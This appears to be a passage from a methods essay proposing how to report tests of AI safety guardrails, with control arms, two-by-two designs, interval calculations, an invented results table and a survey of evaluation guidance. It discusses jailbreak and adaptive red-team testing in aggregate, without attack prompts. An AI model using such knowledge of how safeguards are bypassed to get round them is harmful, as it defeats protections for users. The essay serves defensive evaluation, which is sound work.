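Authors also have to name the main comparison, because a two-by-two trial can estimate a treatment's main effect, averaged over patients with and without the other treatment, or its simple effect in either group. Kahan and colleagues note that the main effect usually doesn't reflect how treatments are used in practice.

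The same is true of guardrails, because the average effect across two systems doesn't describe the one a developer deploys. In the earlier two-by-two example, the safety rule cut attack success by 10 points without extra reasoning and by 8 points with it. A developer who plans to release the version with extra reasoning should name the 8-point effect as the main comparison. This takes more data, because only two of the four systems contribute to the estimate. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 400 separate attacks per system, compared with about 190 for the 9-point average.

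Researchers have to make this choice before they see the results. Some test for an interaction first and use the average if they don't find one, but Kahan and colleagues advise against this because it can bias the result.

Finally, authors should report the outcome in each group and the size of the interaction, with its margin of error and the scale used to measure it. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that results by group become unwieldy in large designs, since six on-off factors produce 64 groups. AI evaluators can handle this more easily by publishing a data file with one row per group.

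A checklist doesn't guarantee good reports. Bührer and colleagues examined cardiovascular trials published in leading journals after the 2010 version of CONSORT and found that about three quarters still reported co-interventions inadequately.

### What AI guidance asks for

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) asks AI companies to publish test results from before and after they add safety measures, or mitigations, to a model. The "before" tests measure what dangerous things the model can do, and the "after" tests measure whether it refuses to do them, including under attack. Readers need the "after" results to know whether the safeguards work, and the "before" results to know whether the model looks safe only because it lacks dangerous skills and how much harm would follow if attackers got past the safeguards.

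They illustrate the idea with four models:

| Model | Correct answers on hazardous chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without their safeguards, so the first column comes from the released models, tested on questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry knowledge, so knowledge doesn't explain why GPT-4o complied so much more often. But o1 also reasons before it answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of safeguards. The two columns also measure different things. To measure how much a safeguard reduces compliance, an evaluator has to run the same dangerous requests with and without it.

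The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) includes that comparison. The voluntary guideline advises developers to "consider" testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. The institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency, and the latest version of the guideline appears to be the January 2025 second draft. The comparison uses the same backbone model throughout but doesn't control for the extra computation, text or model calls that the safeguards add.

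In its February 2025 principles for safeguard evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Developers can meet these requirements by testing all the safeguards together. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of posts through late October 2026, includes no revised version of the principles.

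MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, uses a different before-and-after comparison. Its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark tests the same system first with ordinary harmful prompts and then with jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference in safety scores the Resilience Gap. All 39 models it tested scored worse on the jailbreaks than on the ordinary prompts. The benchmark's current version, 0.5, is a draft.

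The gap measures how much the attacks reduce a system's safety, not how much a guardrail improves it. Suppose a system gives safe answers to 95% of ordinary harmful prompts and 75% of jailbreaks, a gap of 20 points. If a new release scores 97% and 85%, the gap has shrunk to 12 points, but either a new filter or a new backbone could have caused the change. Readers also need the two scores themselves, because a system that scored 60% and 58% would have a gap of only 2 points but be much less safe than either release.

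GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* has the broadest list of measures. It recommends reporting false-positive rates on harmless prompts, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs after a bypass. Developers should report these for each major way of offering the model, because its safeguards can differ between platforms.

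Other recent guidance is about measuring capability. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2. In August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, also from NIST, introduced a general method for planning assessments. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on STREAM, a reporting standard that initially covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

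*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and has the support of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It comes closest to stating the problem of bundled gains when it recommends that evaluators check whether what they are measuring has several components, and measure these separately or in a way that doesn't confound the result. But the document is mainly about capability tests and explicitly excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results.

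*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and makes ten recommendations. Several would improve a report on a guardrail. One is to state which risks a test leaves out, which only 34% of the benchmarks did. None of the ten is about what to compare a defended system with.

### A proposed standard

The following standard is a proposal that no official body has adopted. An "arm", as in clinical trials, is one of the versions being compared.

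1. List everything that differs between the old system and the defended one: model versions, prompts, training data, model calls, token budgets, and time spent on tuning and debugging. Readers need the list to see what else could explain a gain, and evaluators need it to build the control. It should be exact. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording access dates, sampling settings and the judge's version, because even a small change to a prompt can affect the results.
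2. Test an undefended arm and a capability-matched arm alongside the defended one. Comparing the defended system with the undefended arm shows what the whole release achieved, and comparing it with the matched arm shows what the safety component added. If the component is a prompt or a model call, the matched arm can use a sham version of it.
3. Use a two-by-two design if the safety component may depend on another part, such as longer reasoning. A result from one setting might not hold in the other. Name the main comparison before testing.
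4. Report attack success, over-refusal, benign utility and cost for every arm. A defense can improve one of these at the expense of another, and the cost figures help to show whether the matched arm really had the same resources. Reports on agents should add utility under attack.
5. Give attackers equal effort against every arm, and describe that effort. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft asks for the red team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes another way to compare systems, which is to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.
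6. Test with prompts that nobody used to build or tune the defense, and include attacks designed for the new system. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but NIST found that attacks developed specifically for the new model succeeded far more often.
7. Hide from the judge which arm produced each answer. If the judge is a language model, compare its verdicts with those of people on a representative sample, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for all automated scoring.
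8. Give a 95% interval for every difference that supports a claim. Attacks that are variants of one another are not independent, and the interval has to allow for that. NIST reports that generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method for grouped data, often give more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.
9. Word the claim to fit the design, so that readers don't credit the safety component with the effect of the whole release.

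### A minimal results table

Suppose a developer moves a chatbot to a new backbone and adds a second model call that checks each draft answer against safety rules. The matched arm has the new backbone too, but its second call checks each draft for clarity. All three arms face the same 400 attacks, 1,000 harmless requests and 500 ordinary tasks. These results are invented:

| | Undefended | Capability-matched | Defended | Defended minus matched (95% interval) |
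|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 40% | 24% | 14% | −10.0 points (−14.3 to −5.7) |
| Over-refusal | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% | +2.3 points (+1.1 to +3.5) |
| Benign utility | 70% | 79% | 77% | −2.0 points (−4.7 to +0.7) |
| Cost per request | 1.0¢ | 1.7¢ | 1.7¢ | 0 |

The matched column shows that 16 points of the 26-point drop in attack success came with the new backbone and the extra call, as did the entire 7-point gain in benign utility. With only the undefended and defended columns, both changes would seem to come entirely from the safety check.

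The intervals in the last column depend on how individual attacks turned out. Here, 60 attacks succeeded only against the matched arm and 20 only against the defended one, so

difference = (60 − 20) / 400 = 10 points

standard error = √[60 + 20 − (60 − 20)² / 400] / 400 = 2.2 points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A report should include the counts of 60 and 20, because readers can't calculate them from the percentages.

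The over-refusal row suggests that stricter refusal could account for most of the ten-point gain. If every failed attack counts as a correct refusal, d′ is 2.72 for the matched arm and 2.78 for the defended one, so the safety check hardly improved the system's ability to tell attacks from harmless requests. If the matched system had been strict enough to refuse 4.5% of harmless requests, its attack success would have fallen from 24% to about 15%. The check still stops attacks, but a stricter threshold might do nearly as well with less overhead.

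The report should give results for adaptive attackers in a separate row, with the number of attempts allowed. These attackers adjust their prompts to the system's responses, so each arm faces different prompts, but the evaluator can still pair the results by what the attacker was trying to obtain.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Evidence | Strongest claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
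| The old release compared with the new one | "The new release lets through fewer of these attacks." | Which change was responsible |
| The defended arm compared with a capability-matched arm | "With this backbone, the safety check cut attack success by 10 points on these attacks." | Whether it would work as well in another setting |
| A two-by-two experiment with a narrow interval for the interaction | "The safety check works with and without longer reasoning, and the two effects differ by at most 5 points." | Whether this holds for other backbones and attacks |

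All three claims are about particular attacks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* therefore recommends calling an attack success rate an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because readers could mistake a probability for the chance of harm in real use.

The paper also shows how far apart the two can be. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 19.4% of those about violence and extremism, about a ninefold difference. Requests about violence were also about sixteen times as common, so by this formula unrefused ones would come up about 140 times as often. (The paper prints a higher figure for violence, apparently because the calculation swapped the prevalence of two categories.)

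A claim that a defense reduces real harm requires a further argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical developer in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer enters that estimate into a model of how much the AI assistant would help people who want to misuse it. A matched control helps a developer who has accepted the whole system decide which parts must stay, but it doesn't replace this step.

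### Cost, closed models and secrecy

In automated tests, an extra arm often costs little. Each arm in the example takes 1,900 runs. At the prices in the table, all three arms would cost about $84, including $32 for the matched arm, plus the cost of judging the answers. Adaptive attacks are more expensive. With 200 attempts at each of 400 goals, one arm could take 80,000 runs, or about $1,360 at 1.7 cents each, plus the cost of running the attacker.

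Several defenses with similar resources can share one matched arm. Evaluators can also stop testing an arm once its results are precise enough, and UK AISI's open-source tool optstop is designed for this. If they do, they should publish the stopping rule, as CONSORT requires, because stopping as soon as the defense looks good would exaggerate its effect.

Human attackers are the main expense. If a developer can afford to use them in only two arms and the claim is about the safety component, it should use them in the matched and defended arms and run automated attacks in the undefended arm. The developer then has no human-tested figure for the release as a whole and shouldn't imply that it does.

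Outside evaluators usually can't remove the safeguards a company has built into a closed model. This matters little when they are testing their own guardrail on top of the model, because the company's safeguards are in every arm and the comparison measures what the new guardrail adds to them. Customers often want to know this, although the same guardrail might add more to a less protected model.

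Only someone with access to a version of the model without the company's own safeguards can test how much those safeguards contribute. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government AI security institutes this access under strict security. They also report that Anthropic tested the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not clearly define the term. A company that uses such a version as its undefended arm should say how it made the version, since extra training to remove refusals could change other abilities.

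An evaluator could also test a similar guardrail on an open model, but the result might not carry over. In *NRT-Bench*, the same guardrails reduced attack success for one model and increased it for another. Without the right access, evaluators can report only how well the complete product resisted attack.

The third objection is that a detailed report could help attackers. They could use working jailbreaks, the exact wording of a safety prompt and the threshold of a filter. The average attack success rate of each arm is much less useful to them, because it doesn't show how any attack worked.

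Existing guidance allows reports to omit sensitive details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the evaluation. The AI Security Institute suggests publishing a redacted version of the developer's case and sharing more detail with trusted third parties. In the most sensitive cases, the U.S. AI Safety Institute would let developers share documentation only with national security authorities.

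To meet the proposed standard, a developer could publish the results table with a general description of each change, such as "a second model call of about 700 tokens", and give the prompts and the full list of changes to an outside reviewer. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld test prompts, a short code that would reveal any later change to them.

### A smaller version for small teams

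A small team can drop the undefended arm and the two-by-two design if it claims only that the safety component helps in one particular system. It would still need:

- a one-page list of what changed;
- a defended arm and a capability-matched arm, tested on about 160 shared attacks that played no part in building the defense;
- one automated attacker that adapts to each arm, with the same number of attempts against both;
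- 300 harmless requests and a set of ordinary tasks;
- about 100 answers that a person judges without knowing which arm they came from;
- the four measures for both arms, with an interval for each difference.

If the true results resembled those in the example, 160 attacks would give the team about an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference between the two arms. The team would often miss a five-point difference. The 300 harmless requests can reveal only large problems with over-refusal, because even if the defended system refused none of them, its true over-refusal rate could be about 1%.

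The team should test the matched arm first. If almost no attacks succeed against it, as in Shavit's pilot with GPT-5.2, the safety component has little to prevent, and the team needs harder attacks before it tests the defended arm.
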